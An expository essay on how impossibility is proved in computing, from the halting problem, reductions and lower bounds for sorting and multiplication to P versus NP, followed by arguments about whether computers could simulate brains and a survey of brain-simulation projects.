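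A claim that computers can never do something is easier to test if the task is fixed beforehand. In the 1960s Paul Armer, a computer scientist at RAND, asked critics to name a clearly defined task that only people could then do, and that everyone would therefore accept as thinking. Dreyfus named using natural language, guessing riddles and recognizing varied and distorted patterns. His claim was specific enough to be proved wrong, and for digital computers it was. Of Denning's examples, telling whether a speaker is sarcastic or sincere would meet Armer's requirement, but knowing how a violinist feels would not, since nobody has proposed a result that would count as a machine's success.

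## How impossibility is proved in computing

Computer scientists have proved many impossibility results, and the most famous of the proofs takes only a few lines.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero never does. A tool that could always tell the two kinds apart would be useful to programmers, and even more useful to mathematicians. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception. The tool would settle the conjecture by reporting whether that program stops.

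Turing's 1936 paper ruled out such a tester. His own version dealt with a closely related question, whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever, but textbooks usually give the halting version, as does Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*. It goes like this:

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect tester, H. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always finishes and correctly reports either "stops" or "runs for ever".
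2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it runs H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. (There is nothing odd about such an input. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.)
3. D then does the opposite. If H reports "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Give D its own text. If H reports that D stops, D loops. If H reports that D runs for ever, D stops.
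5. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is perfect. So no perfect tester exists.

The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies to hand-written rules, neural networks, and designs that nobody has thought of yet. A programmer could patch H to give the right answer for D, but the result would be a new tester, and the same recipe would produce a new program that it gets wrong.

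Mathematicians call this kind of argument diagonalization. Suppose a table lists every program down the side and the text of every program along the top, and each cell records whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. D does the opposite of what each cell on the diagonal records, so its behaviour cannot match any row. But if H existed, D would be a program and would have a row, so H cannot exist.

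The theorem rules out only a single program that is right about every program. Zhang stresses that such limits do not make individual cases unsolvable. The proof does not apply to a tester that may also answer "don't know", and such tools are useful. In 2006 Microsoft researchers described one, called Terminator, that could prove that many real device drivers would not get stuck. Zhang is interested in the difference between the general problem and its cases because of cryptography. A cipher is secure only if the particular puzzles it generates are hard, and a theorem that no method solves all puzzles does not guarantee that.

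Whether one particular program ever stops is always computable. One program can print "stops" whatever its input is, and another can always print "runs for ever". One of them gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. So an uncomputable task must have infinitely many possible inputs. No single achievement, such as composing a particular symphony, can be uncomputable, because some program prints the score. Anyone who claims that brains do something uncomputable therefore has to name an infinite family of questions.

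### Reductions

Once mathematicians had proved one problem unsolvable, they could prove others unsolvable more easily using reductions. A reduction shows that a method for solving the new problem would also solve the one already known to be unsolvable.

Arithmetic provides a simple example. Suppose a calculator's multiplication key is broken but its squaring key still works. The owner can still multiply any two numbers *a* and *b*, because

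*a* × *b* = ((*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*²) ÷ 2.

Two numbers can be multiplied by squaring their sum, subtracting the square of each, and halving the result. For 7 × 5, this gives (144 − 49 − 25) ÷ 2 = 35. Multiplication therefore reduces to three squarings and a few simple steps, so squaring cannot be much easier than multiplication. If someone proved that multiplying large numbers takes a certain amount of work, squaring them would have to take at least about a third of that amount, apart from a few additions.

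The same method shows that other problems are uncomputable. Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program will ever print "hello". To find out whether a program stops, we could delete all its printing commands and add a line at the end that prints "hello". The altered program would print "hello" if and only if the original stops, so the tool could tell us whether any program stops. Since no tool can do that, the "hello" tool cannot exist either.

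Some reductions connect computing to older problems in mathematics. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure to tell whether an equation such as *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has whole-number solutions. (This one does, for instance *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.) Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no procedure works for every such equation. The proof uses a reduction that turns any program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Zhang notes that checking a proposed solution is easy, but searching without success, however long, does not show that none exists.

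A reduction proves a task impossible by showing that doing it would solve a problem already known to be impossible. It is easy to get this backwards and show instead that solving the impossible problem would make the task possible, which doesn't prove the task impossible. For example, a halting tester could solve any Sudoku by testing a program that stops only if it finds a valid grid, but Sudoku is still computable.

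### A lower bound for sorting

No program can solve the halting problem or certain related problems. Most tasks that interest people are computable, so impossibility proofs for them instead show that every method needs at least a stated number of steps. Such a proof is called a lower bound.

Sorting has one of the simplest impossibility proofs. Ten cards lie face down, each with a different number on it. A helper compares any two cards you choose and reports which has the larger number, but gives no other information. How many comparisons does it take, in the worst case, to put the cards in order?

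The cards could be in any of 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so a method that makes *k* comparisons can produce at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different records of results. If two starting orders led to the same record, the method would rearrange the cards in the same way both times and sort at least one of the two orders incorrectly. So 2<sup>*k*</sup> must be at least 3,628,800. Twenty-one comparisons allow only 2,097,152 records, which is too few, and 22 allow 4,194,304. Every method therefore needs at least 22 comparisons for some starting order.

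There is a method that needs only 22 comparisons, so the bound is exact for ten cards. It is too low for twelve cards, where the same count gives 29 but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that the true number is 30. For a million cards the bound is about 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 19 million.

The bound holds only for methods that rely on comparing the cards with each other. If the cards carry the numbers 1 to 10 and the sorter may read them, each card can go straight to its place without any comparisons. Postal workers sort letters into pigeonholes this way. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover pigeonhole sorting.

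### Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication

When nobody has found a proof, people often guess at the limit. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he believed multiplying two *n*-digit numbers must take about *n*² steps. The school method takes about that many because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. People had been multiplying for thousands of years, and Kolmogorov thought they would have found a faster method if there were one.

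Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, found a faster method within a week. To multiply 52 by 34, the school method needs four small products: 5 × 3, 5 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's needs three:

- The tens digits give 5 × 3 = 15.
- The units digits give 2 × 4 = 8.
- The sums of the digits give (5 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 49.

Subtracting 15 and 8 from 49 leaves 26, the sum of the two cross products, 5 × 4 and 2 × 3. The answer is 15 hundreds, 26 tens and 8 units, or 1,500 + 260 + 8 = 1,768.

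Trading one multiplication for some extra additions doesn't help with two-digit numbers, but the trick also works when the "digits" are themselves long numbers, and it can be applied again to each of the three smaller products. Each doubling of the length then multiplies the work by three instead of four. For numbers of 1,024 digits, which is ten doublings, the school method needs 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 small products and Karatsuba's about 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049. The work in Karatsuba's method grows roughly as *n*<sup>1.58</sup> for *n*-digit numbers. In 2011, Aaronson cited methods whose work grows only slightly faster than *n*.

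Kolmogorov's evidence was that people had failed for thousands of years to find a faster way to multiply, but hardly anyone in that time had looked for a method that was faster only for very long numbers.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common jobs computers do. Each entry of the product combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other, so the obvious method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a shortcut much like Karatsuba's. It multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

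The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It cannot be less than 2, because a method has to produce all *n*² entries of the answer. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) lists the records that followed Strassen's, down to 2.371339 and then 2.371177. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this over the decades, although he saw no strong argument either way.

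The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. OpenAI's models found the upper bound, a proof that methods with that exponent exist, in early October 2026. Mathematicians soon found other proofs, including *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, which gives an explicit algorithm, whereas OpenAI's proof showed only that one exists. OpenAI released the lower bound on 24 November. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the theorem shows that, for every *n*, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million. The best earlier lower bounds were small multiples of *n*², such as 2.5*n*², which show only that the exponent is at least 2.

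According to Maier, the lower bound is proved by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to compress a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Compressing the network repeatedly would eventually make it smaller than a separate theorem allows. Like Turing's proof, this one assumes only that the algorithm works as claimed.

Between the two announcements, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that no combination of the ingredients in its own method could give an exponent below 9/4. A completely different method might still have done better, and only the November proof ruled this out.

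### How other beliefs about limits have fared

Experts' unproved beliefs about limits can be wrong in either direction. Kolmogorov overestimated the difficulty of multiplication, and the people who expected ω to be 2 underestimated the difficulty of matrix multiplication.

The fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* data points, and no one had improved on that growth rate since the 1960s. Aaronson reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI first improved it slightly and then, in November, proved that about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations are enough in one standard model, and that no algorithm in that model can achieve a slower growth rate.

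The other was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for *n* yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs exponential time, even if the base is smaller than 2. Researchers had used it to derive many lower bounds for other problems. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. The hypothesis no longer supports the lower bounds derived from it, though some may still be true.

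The refutation has no practical effect. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm beats trying every combination only when a problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Theorems about growth rates describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they may reveal little about problems of a realistic size. The same is true of lower bounds, unless they come with actual numbers, as those for sorting and matrix multiplication do.

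Other beliefs about limits turned out to be right. The Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many problems are hard to find, was proved in 2026. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, had predicted in 2006 that someone would prove it by 2011. In the blog post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he admits that by January 2026 he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months.

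### P versus NP

The most important unproved belief about the limits of computing is that some problems whose solutions are quick to check cannot be solved quickly. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes little time to check, but finding the solution can take much longer. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

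Kurt Gödel raised essentially this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson describes. He asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A machine can do it by trying every string of that length. But for proofs of 1,000 symbols, even written in just zeros and ones, it would have to check 2<sup>1000</sup> strings, and the stars would burn out long before it finished. Gödel saw no obvious way to rule out a much faster method. If one existed, he wrote, machines could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

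Thousands of problems in NP, including 3-SAT and a generalised form of Sudoku, are "NP-complete", which means that every problem in NP reduces to each of them. A fast method for any one of them would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in large part because nobody has found such a method in decades of trying.

No one has proved that P and NP differ. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, reported on 3 December 2026 that the question remains open. Aaronson was 97% confident that they differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that he lowered this to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, was refuted, and raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture on 23 November. Two days later he wrote that he felt for the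 first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed that related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in 1979. It shows why lower bounds are so hard to prove. For a two-by-two matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of very many products, and they still differ only in the minus signs on some of the determinant's terms. With 20 rows there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> terms, yet a computer can work out the determinant in a few thousand operations, because the minus signs allow shortcuts that avoid writing out the terms. Proving a lower bound for the permanent requires ruling out every possible shortcut.

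Anthropic's proof does that for algebraic circuits, which start from the matrix entries and fixed numbers and can only add and multiply, reusing earlier results any number of times. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the size of such a circuit must grow faster than any power of *n*. The size may still grow more slowly than 2<sup>*n*</sup>, roughly what the best known method takes. The result does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do things these circuits cannot, such as examine the individual digits of a number.

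### Three barriers to a proof

Researchers have failed to prove that P and NP differ, and they have shown that three broad families of argument cannot prove it.

The relativization barrier dates from 1975, when Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied programs that can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of one particular kind in a single step. Many proofs, including Turing's halting proof, work just as well with an oracle as without one. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes finding solutions as easy as checking them, so P equals NP. With another, P and NP differ. That second oracle can contain a secret password, so that checking a guess takes one question but finding the password may take an exponential number. If a proof settling P versus NP worked with every oracle, its conclusion would be false for one of these two. Any such proof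 therefore has to use some fact about computation that doesn't hold with every oracle.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. To show that a function needs a large circuit, researchers usually look for a property that no function with a small circuit has, then show that their function has it. Razborov and Rudich noticed that in nearly all known proofs the property was also easy to test for, and that most functions picked at random had it. Cryptographers have designed functions that small circuits can compute but whose outputs look random. Such a test could distinguish these functions from random ones, which would break codes that rely on them. So if those functions are as secure as cryptographers believe, no proof of this type can show that P and NP differ.

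In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added the algebrization barrier. Researchers had found a way around relativization by turning logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. Researchers can then put in numbers other than 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the original formula but reveal facts about it. Several major theorems came from this idea, but Aaronson and Wigderson showed that it isn't enough to settle P versus NP. Proofs of this kind still work when programs can consult an oracle in algebraic form, and some of these oracles make P equal to NP while others make them differ.

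These barriers limit methods of proof and are not evidence that P equals NP. Researchers also learn from them what a successful proof must look like. Aaronson thinks proofs of VP ≠ VNP should escape the natural proofs barrier because they end in a diagonalization. A diagonalization constructs one specific exception, so it does not need a property that most functions share.

### Physical impossibility

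In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine solutions to four problems that kept attracting amateurs. Three were geometrical constructions using only a ruler and compasses: doubling a cube, trisecting an angle and squaring a circle. The fourth was building a perpetual motion machine. The Academy was right about all four, but nobody had yet proved that any of the geometrical constructions was impossible. Pierre Wantzel proved it for the cube and the angle in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann for the circle in 1882.

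No one has proved perpetual motion impossible in the same sense. The conservation of energy, a law physicists established in the 1840s, rules it out. Like a mathematical proof, the law covers designs nobody has drawn yet, so a physicist can reject plans for a wheel whose hinged weights supposedly keep it turning without finding the mistake. But the law rests on observation. Physicists have tested it in engines, chemical reactions, living bodies and particle collisions, and have used it to make successful predictions. An experiment could in principle contradict it, whereas no experiment could show that 21 comparisons are enough to sort ten cards.

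Conclusions about real computers often combine mathematics and physics. A mathematical proof may show that a method takes 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, but the conclusion that no machine will ever complete them depends on physics, because the universe contains a limited amount of matter and energy. Brains are subject to the same physical limits, so a physical argument that applies only to computers has to identify a relevant difference in how the two work.

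An impossibility claim about computers and brains could rest on a law of nature instead of a theorem. Like conservation of energy, that law would need to be precise and supported by many independent tests.

### What a proof needs

An argument that computers can never perform some task has to meet five requirements to count as a proof:

1. The task is defined. It must be clear what the possible inputs are and which outputs count as correct. This matters even when a computer checks the proof, because, as Gasarch points out, someone may have translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one they meant.
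2. The class of machines is defined. "Computers" is too vague when cost matters. Aaronson notes that a quantum computer could solve some problems in polynomial time for which no one knows a comparably fast method on an ordinary computer.
3. The argument covers every machine in that class, including those that work in ways nobody has imagined.
4. The premises are established, by proof or, for a physical claim, by thorough testing. A theorem that depends on an unproved assumption shows only what would follow if the assumption were true.
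5. The same reasoning does not give an equally good "proof" of something known to be false.

The last requirement can quickly show that an argument is faulty, even before anyone finds the fault. Philosophers say that an argument which fails it "proves too much". For instance, someone might argue that computing the permanent must be slow because it is a sum of so many terms. The same argument would show that computing the determinant is slow, but the determinant can be computed quickly. Similarly, someone might argue that a computer can't quickly find the shortest route across a country because there are more possible routes than atoms in the universe. But satellite navigation does this in seconds, by discarding huge numbers of routes at once without examining them.

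Some common arguments against AI fail because their reasoning also leads to false conclusions. One is that a program only follows instructions that people wrote, so it cannot do anything better than they can. By that reasoning, no chess program could beat its own programmers, but Deep Blue beat the world champion. Another is that a computer cannot understand anything because its parts understand nothing and merely obey fixed laws. The same reasoning would imply that people understand nothing, since neurons also understand nothing and obey fixed laws.

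An argument that proves too much may still have a true conclusion. The permanent is hard for algebraic circuits, although counting its terms does not prove it. Repairing such an argument requires adding a premise that is true of the task in question and false of the counterexample. For the argument about parts, the premise would have to identify a difference between neurons and transistors that matters for understanding.

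## What would have to be shown about the brain

Anyone who claims that computers can never do what brains do must show both that computers have a limit and that brains don't share it. No program can solve the halting problem, for example, but people cannot solve it either. A program that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture either stops or runs for ever, and mathematicians have worked for more than two centuries without finding out which. Showing that brains can do an uncomputable task is very hard, because everything a person ever says or does is finite.

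### The lookup table

The table of all possible conversations that Aaronson imagined applies this point to Turing's test. The full argument has five steps:

1. People decide that they are dealing with another mind after exchanging a limited amount of information, often within seconds. Aaronson's limit of 10<sup>20</sup> bits is generous, since a century of video at ten million bits a second comes to only about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.
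2. Within that limit, a conversation can go in only finitely many ways.
3. At each point in each possible conversation, there is something that a given person would say next, so a finite table can list the reply for every case.
4. A Turing machine can hold any finite table in its rules and look up the replies.
5. So some program replies exactly as that person would.

The argument does not depend on how the person arrives at a reply. Even if the brain relied on uncomputable physics or an immortal soul, the replies would still form a finite list. If the person might answer in several ways, the table can list any one of them.

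McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea of such a table to a passing remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy in 1956 and a full treatment by Ned Block in 1981. Block imagined a list of all the hour-long typed conversations in which one party comes across as a sensible person. His machine finds one that begins with the conversation so far and types its next line. McDermott points out that this works only if the test has a fixed time limit, because otherwise no finite table would be enough. The table also has to store typing delays, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

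Block concluded that his lookup-table machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and therefore that good answers are not enough for intelligence. McDermott disagrees. He argues that someone could in theory produce the table by mechanically rewriting a program that models a mind, and that we should then credit the table and the program with the same mental states. But neither doubts that the table would give the right replies, and a task is computable if some program gives the right replies.

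In a passage from *Shadows of the Mind* that Aaronson quotes, Penrose considered the table and replied that one could equally well imagine computers full of false theorems. He asked how anyone would know which computer to trust. He granted that a computer might get the right output "purely by chance", but he was mainly concerned with how people decide which mathematical statements are true. Aaronson objects that this abandons the original challenge, since Penrose had offered a task that people can perform and computers cannot, and now wanted to look inside the computer to see how it got its answers. Penrose is right that nearly all possible tables contain nonsense, so knowing that a good one exists doesn't help anyone find it, but a task can be computable even if the program for it is hard to find.

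Someone making the claim could redefine the task as holding a conversation of any length, which has infinitely many cases. Aaronson doubts that this makes sense, because the test is defined by what people do, and their capacity for conversation is finite.

### The claim about exponential resources

Nobody could build the table, because it would need far more entries than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so 10<sup>20</sup> bits allow 2 to the power of 10<sup>20</sup> of them, a number with about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> digits. Even Block's typed version would have to cover more than 10<sup>715</sup> possible opening messages from the judge, if these can be 500 characters long and use only 26 letters and a space.

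The remaining claim is about resources. Aaronson states it as the conjecture that every program able to pass the test needs an amount of some resource, such as time, memory or program length, that grows exponentially with the length of the test. The table would then be essentially the best that any program could do. He thinks Penrose should have said this. If the conjecture is true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a brain, and unlike the claim about computability, it is not trivially false.

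There is little reason to believe the conjecture. A brain holds long conversations with about 86 billion neurons, without doubling in size with every bit it hears. So the conjecture requires neurons to do something that computers can imitate only with enormous computing resources. Language models are also evidence against it. GPT-4.5 was running on ordinary data-centre hardware when judges took it for the human in five-minute chats, while a table covering five minutes of typing would not fit in the universe. A result for one length of test can't refute a claim about growth, but it shows that the table is far from the best program at that length.

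The conjecture would gain support if people could solve NP-complete problems quickly, but such problems are at least as hard for people as for computers. Aaronson suggests two other ways in which brains might be costly to simulate:

- **Unrelated abilities.** Writing great poetry might be hard for computers in a way that has nothing to do with NP-complete problems. But then no efficient program could even *recognise* great poetry. If one could, writing poetry would itself be a problem in NP, since the program could check each attempt.
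- **Hidden patterns.** People might be faster at problems with a pattern that makes the answer obvious. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons will not fit into 1,000 holes without sharing, but the standard logic programs of 2011 would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps.

Aaronson's other examples of problems with hidden patterns were proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms. AI has since proved the local smoothing conjecture and found a faster way to multiply matrices, so this kind of work no longer looks like a human speciality. He also wrote that anyone whose argument relies on such patterns has to say what they are, and why no efficient program could ever detect them.

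A proof that P and NP differ would not establish the conjecture about conversation, because it would concern problems that are hard for people too. Proving the conjecture would also require a mathematical definition of passing for human, which nobody has.

Block, Ian Parberry, Hector Levesque and Stuart Shieber had already discussed the difference between a giant table and a compact program when considering Searle's Chinese Room. Searle's critics argued that a program small enough to exist would need to represent concepts, learn and reason, so it would be much less obvious that it understood nothing. Aaronson takes no position on this argument.

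### The physical Church-Turing thesis

Physics determines whether computers can imitate neurons with a reasonable amount of computation, or at all. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* distinguishes it from the original thesis, which covers only calculation by rote.

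In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can "perfectly" simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", as quoted in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*. An ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer to take its place. He also thought the original thesis rested on his principle as a physical assumption. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* rejects this, since the mathematical theory of computation does not depend on what physical machines can do. But physics determines whether a theorem about Turing machines also limits real devices.

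Comparing computers with brains does not require perfect simulation. *Simulation Quantization (2014)* gives a weaker version, in which a computer can approximate any physical process as closely as required. *Computing over the Reals* gives a stronger version about speed, the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that if a physical device computes something in time *T*, a Turing machine can do it in at most *T* raised to some fixed power. Quantum computers probably violate the extended thesis, because they seem to be far faster at some problems, such as factoring. They do not violate the approximate version, because an ordinary computer can still work out what a quantum computer would do, given enough time.

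Nobody has proved any of these versions, and mathematics alone could not do so, because they are claims about nature. The main evidence for them is that physicists have simulated many kinds of systems. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses (2008)* reports a suggestion that physicists adopt the thesis as an axiom, as they did with the impossibility of perpetual motion. That comparison overstates the evidence for the thesis, because thousands of experiments have tested the exact predictions of energy conservation, while few have looked for an uncomputable process. Still, physicists have found ways to approximate the predictions of their well-tested theories, and have not found a process in nature that they know to be uncomputable.

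### Simulating a brain, premise by premise

The physical thesis supports an argument that computers can do whatever brains do:

1. The brain is a finite physical system, and its behaviour results from physical processes.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation, with suitable inputs and outputs, would perform every task that the brain performs.
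4. Therefore some program performs every task that the brain performs.

Few participants in the debate deny premise 1. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible, but describe their position as a form of strict materialism. Someone who believes that a non-physical soul moves the body can reject premise 1, but would still need to show that the soul does something uncomputable, since a program could imitate a soul that followed rules.

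Premise 2 is the physical Church-Turing thesis. Landgrebe and Smith object that it is only a conjecture, and that the models of modern physics are incomplete and mostly fit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that the argument proves nothing until someone establishes the thesis. But the lack of a good model of a process is not evidence that the process is uncomputable. Their main objection is that nobody could ever obtain the equations and measurements needed to simulate a brain, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if they were known.

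Premise 3 is safe to assume for tasks whose product is information. A proof by a simulated mathematician is a real proof, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Physical tasks also need a robot body that can move as the simulated brain directs. Whether the simulation would be conscious is outside the scope of the argument.

The conclusion is only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone could write or run it. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a brain has roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. A full quantum description of just 300 two-state particles takes 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical simulation would have to leave out most of the physics and still behave like a brain, and neuroscientists do not yet know how much it could leave out.

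### Analogue signals, chaos, noise and quantum effects

Several common objections to simulating brains start from real differences between neurons and digital circuits.

**Analogue signals.** The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, while a computer stores a limited number of digits. In principle, a single voltage could hold infinitely much information, even the answers to every case of the halting problem, in its decimal places. But a brain could use all those digits only if it could measure the voltage with unlimited precision, and random fluctuations prevent that. If a neuron's voltage ranges over 110 millivolts and fluctuations swamp any difference smaller than a hundredth of a millivolt, it has about 11,000 distinguishable levels, which 14 binary digits can represent. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and in 2001 the philosopher Chris Eliasmith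 cited an estimate that they tend to convey only about three to seven bits per spike.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. *Computing over the Reals* gives the example of a coin toss, which is virtually impossible to simulate numerically because the outcome is so sensitive to how the toss begins. This sensitivity makes a particular toss hard to predict, but it does not make the motion uncomputable. If errors double every tenth of a second, ten more binary digits in the starting measurements extend accurate prediction by another second.

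Performing a task doesn't require predicting what one brain will do. A simulated coin that lands heads half the time is as good as a real one for deciding who kicks off. A chess player's next move might depend on a chance fluctuation in one neuron, but a program can play equally well without making the same move. *Computing over the Reals* asks whether any *robust* physical system, one that small disturbances don't upset, is hard to simulate. That is a better question about brains, because an ability that people exercise reliably must withstand the constant disturbances in their brains.

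**Noise.** A Turing machine follows its rules exactly, so it cannot produce truly random behaviour. Engineers can easily add randomness to a computer, for example by connecting it to a radioactive decay detector. But randomness does not make uncomputable questions answerable. Suppose a machine that flips coins gives the right yes-or-no answer more than half the time. An ordinary program can follow every possible sequence of flips until one answer accounts for more than half of the total probability. That answer will be right, though the program may take far longer to find it.

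If brains used quantum effects, ordinary computers might be too slow to simulate them. The simulation would still be computable, because quantum computers compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, as Aaronson notes. A quantum computer might also run the simulation efficiently, so the claim could be true only if it excluded quantum computers. Penrose saw this and proposed that the brain uses a physical process that present quantum theory does not describe.

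### How far brain simulation has come

Researchers can now simulate small brains well enough to reproduce some behaviour, and can run simplified networks as large as a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could simulate the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory. A simulation is enough to refute the claim that computers can never perform a given task.

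The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has the smallest brain that researchers study closely. Neuroscientists have mapped its complete wiring, or connectome, about ten times. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combine this wiring with a simulated body and environment reproduce basic behaviours. But researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, so they cannot yet check a model against the whole nervous system.

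In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a very simple model, which Mineault (2026) describes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses, the contacts between neurons, by one constant. Even so, models of this kind have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming.

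A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system followed in September 2026. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. At a conference in November, researchers presented a digital fly. They had connected a nerve-cord map to a simulated body and linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons that carry commands from the brain became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

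Models of mammal brains are larger but reproduce less of the animal's behavior. In November 2025 a team used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with almost 10 million detailed neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the simulated cortex was in a resting state, like that of a mouse that is not doing anything.

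*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest brain simulation so far. It matched the human brain in size, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 11.2 million processor cores. The researchers estimated how strongly regions connect from brain scans, and drew the delays and strengths of individual synapses from random distributions. The synapses never changed, so the model could not learn. It produced patterns of resting activity for a normal brain and for one with epilepsy. It could not have answered questions, because it was a network the size of a human brain and not a copy of any person's brain.

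A real copy of a human brain would need data that nobody has. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and researchers had fully checked 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Even a perfect wiring map would leave out the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Many models also omit the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

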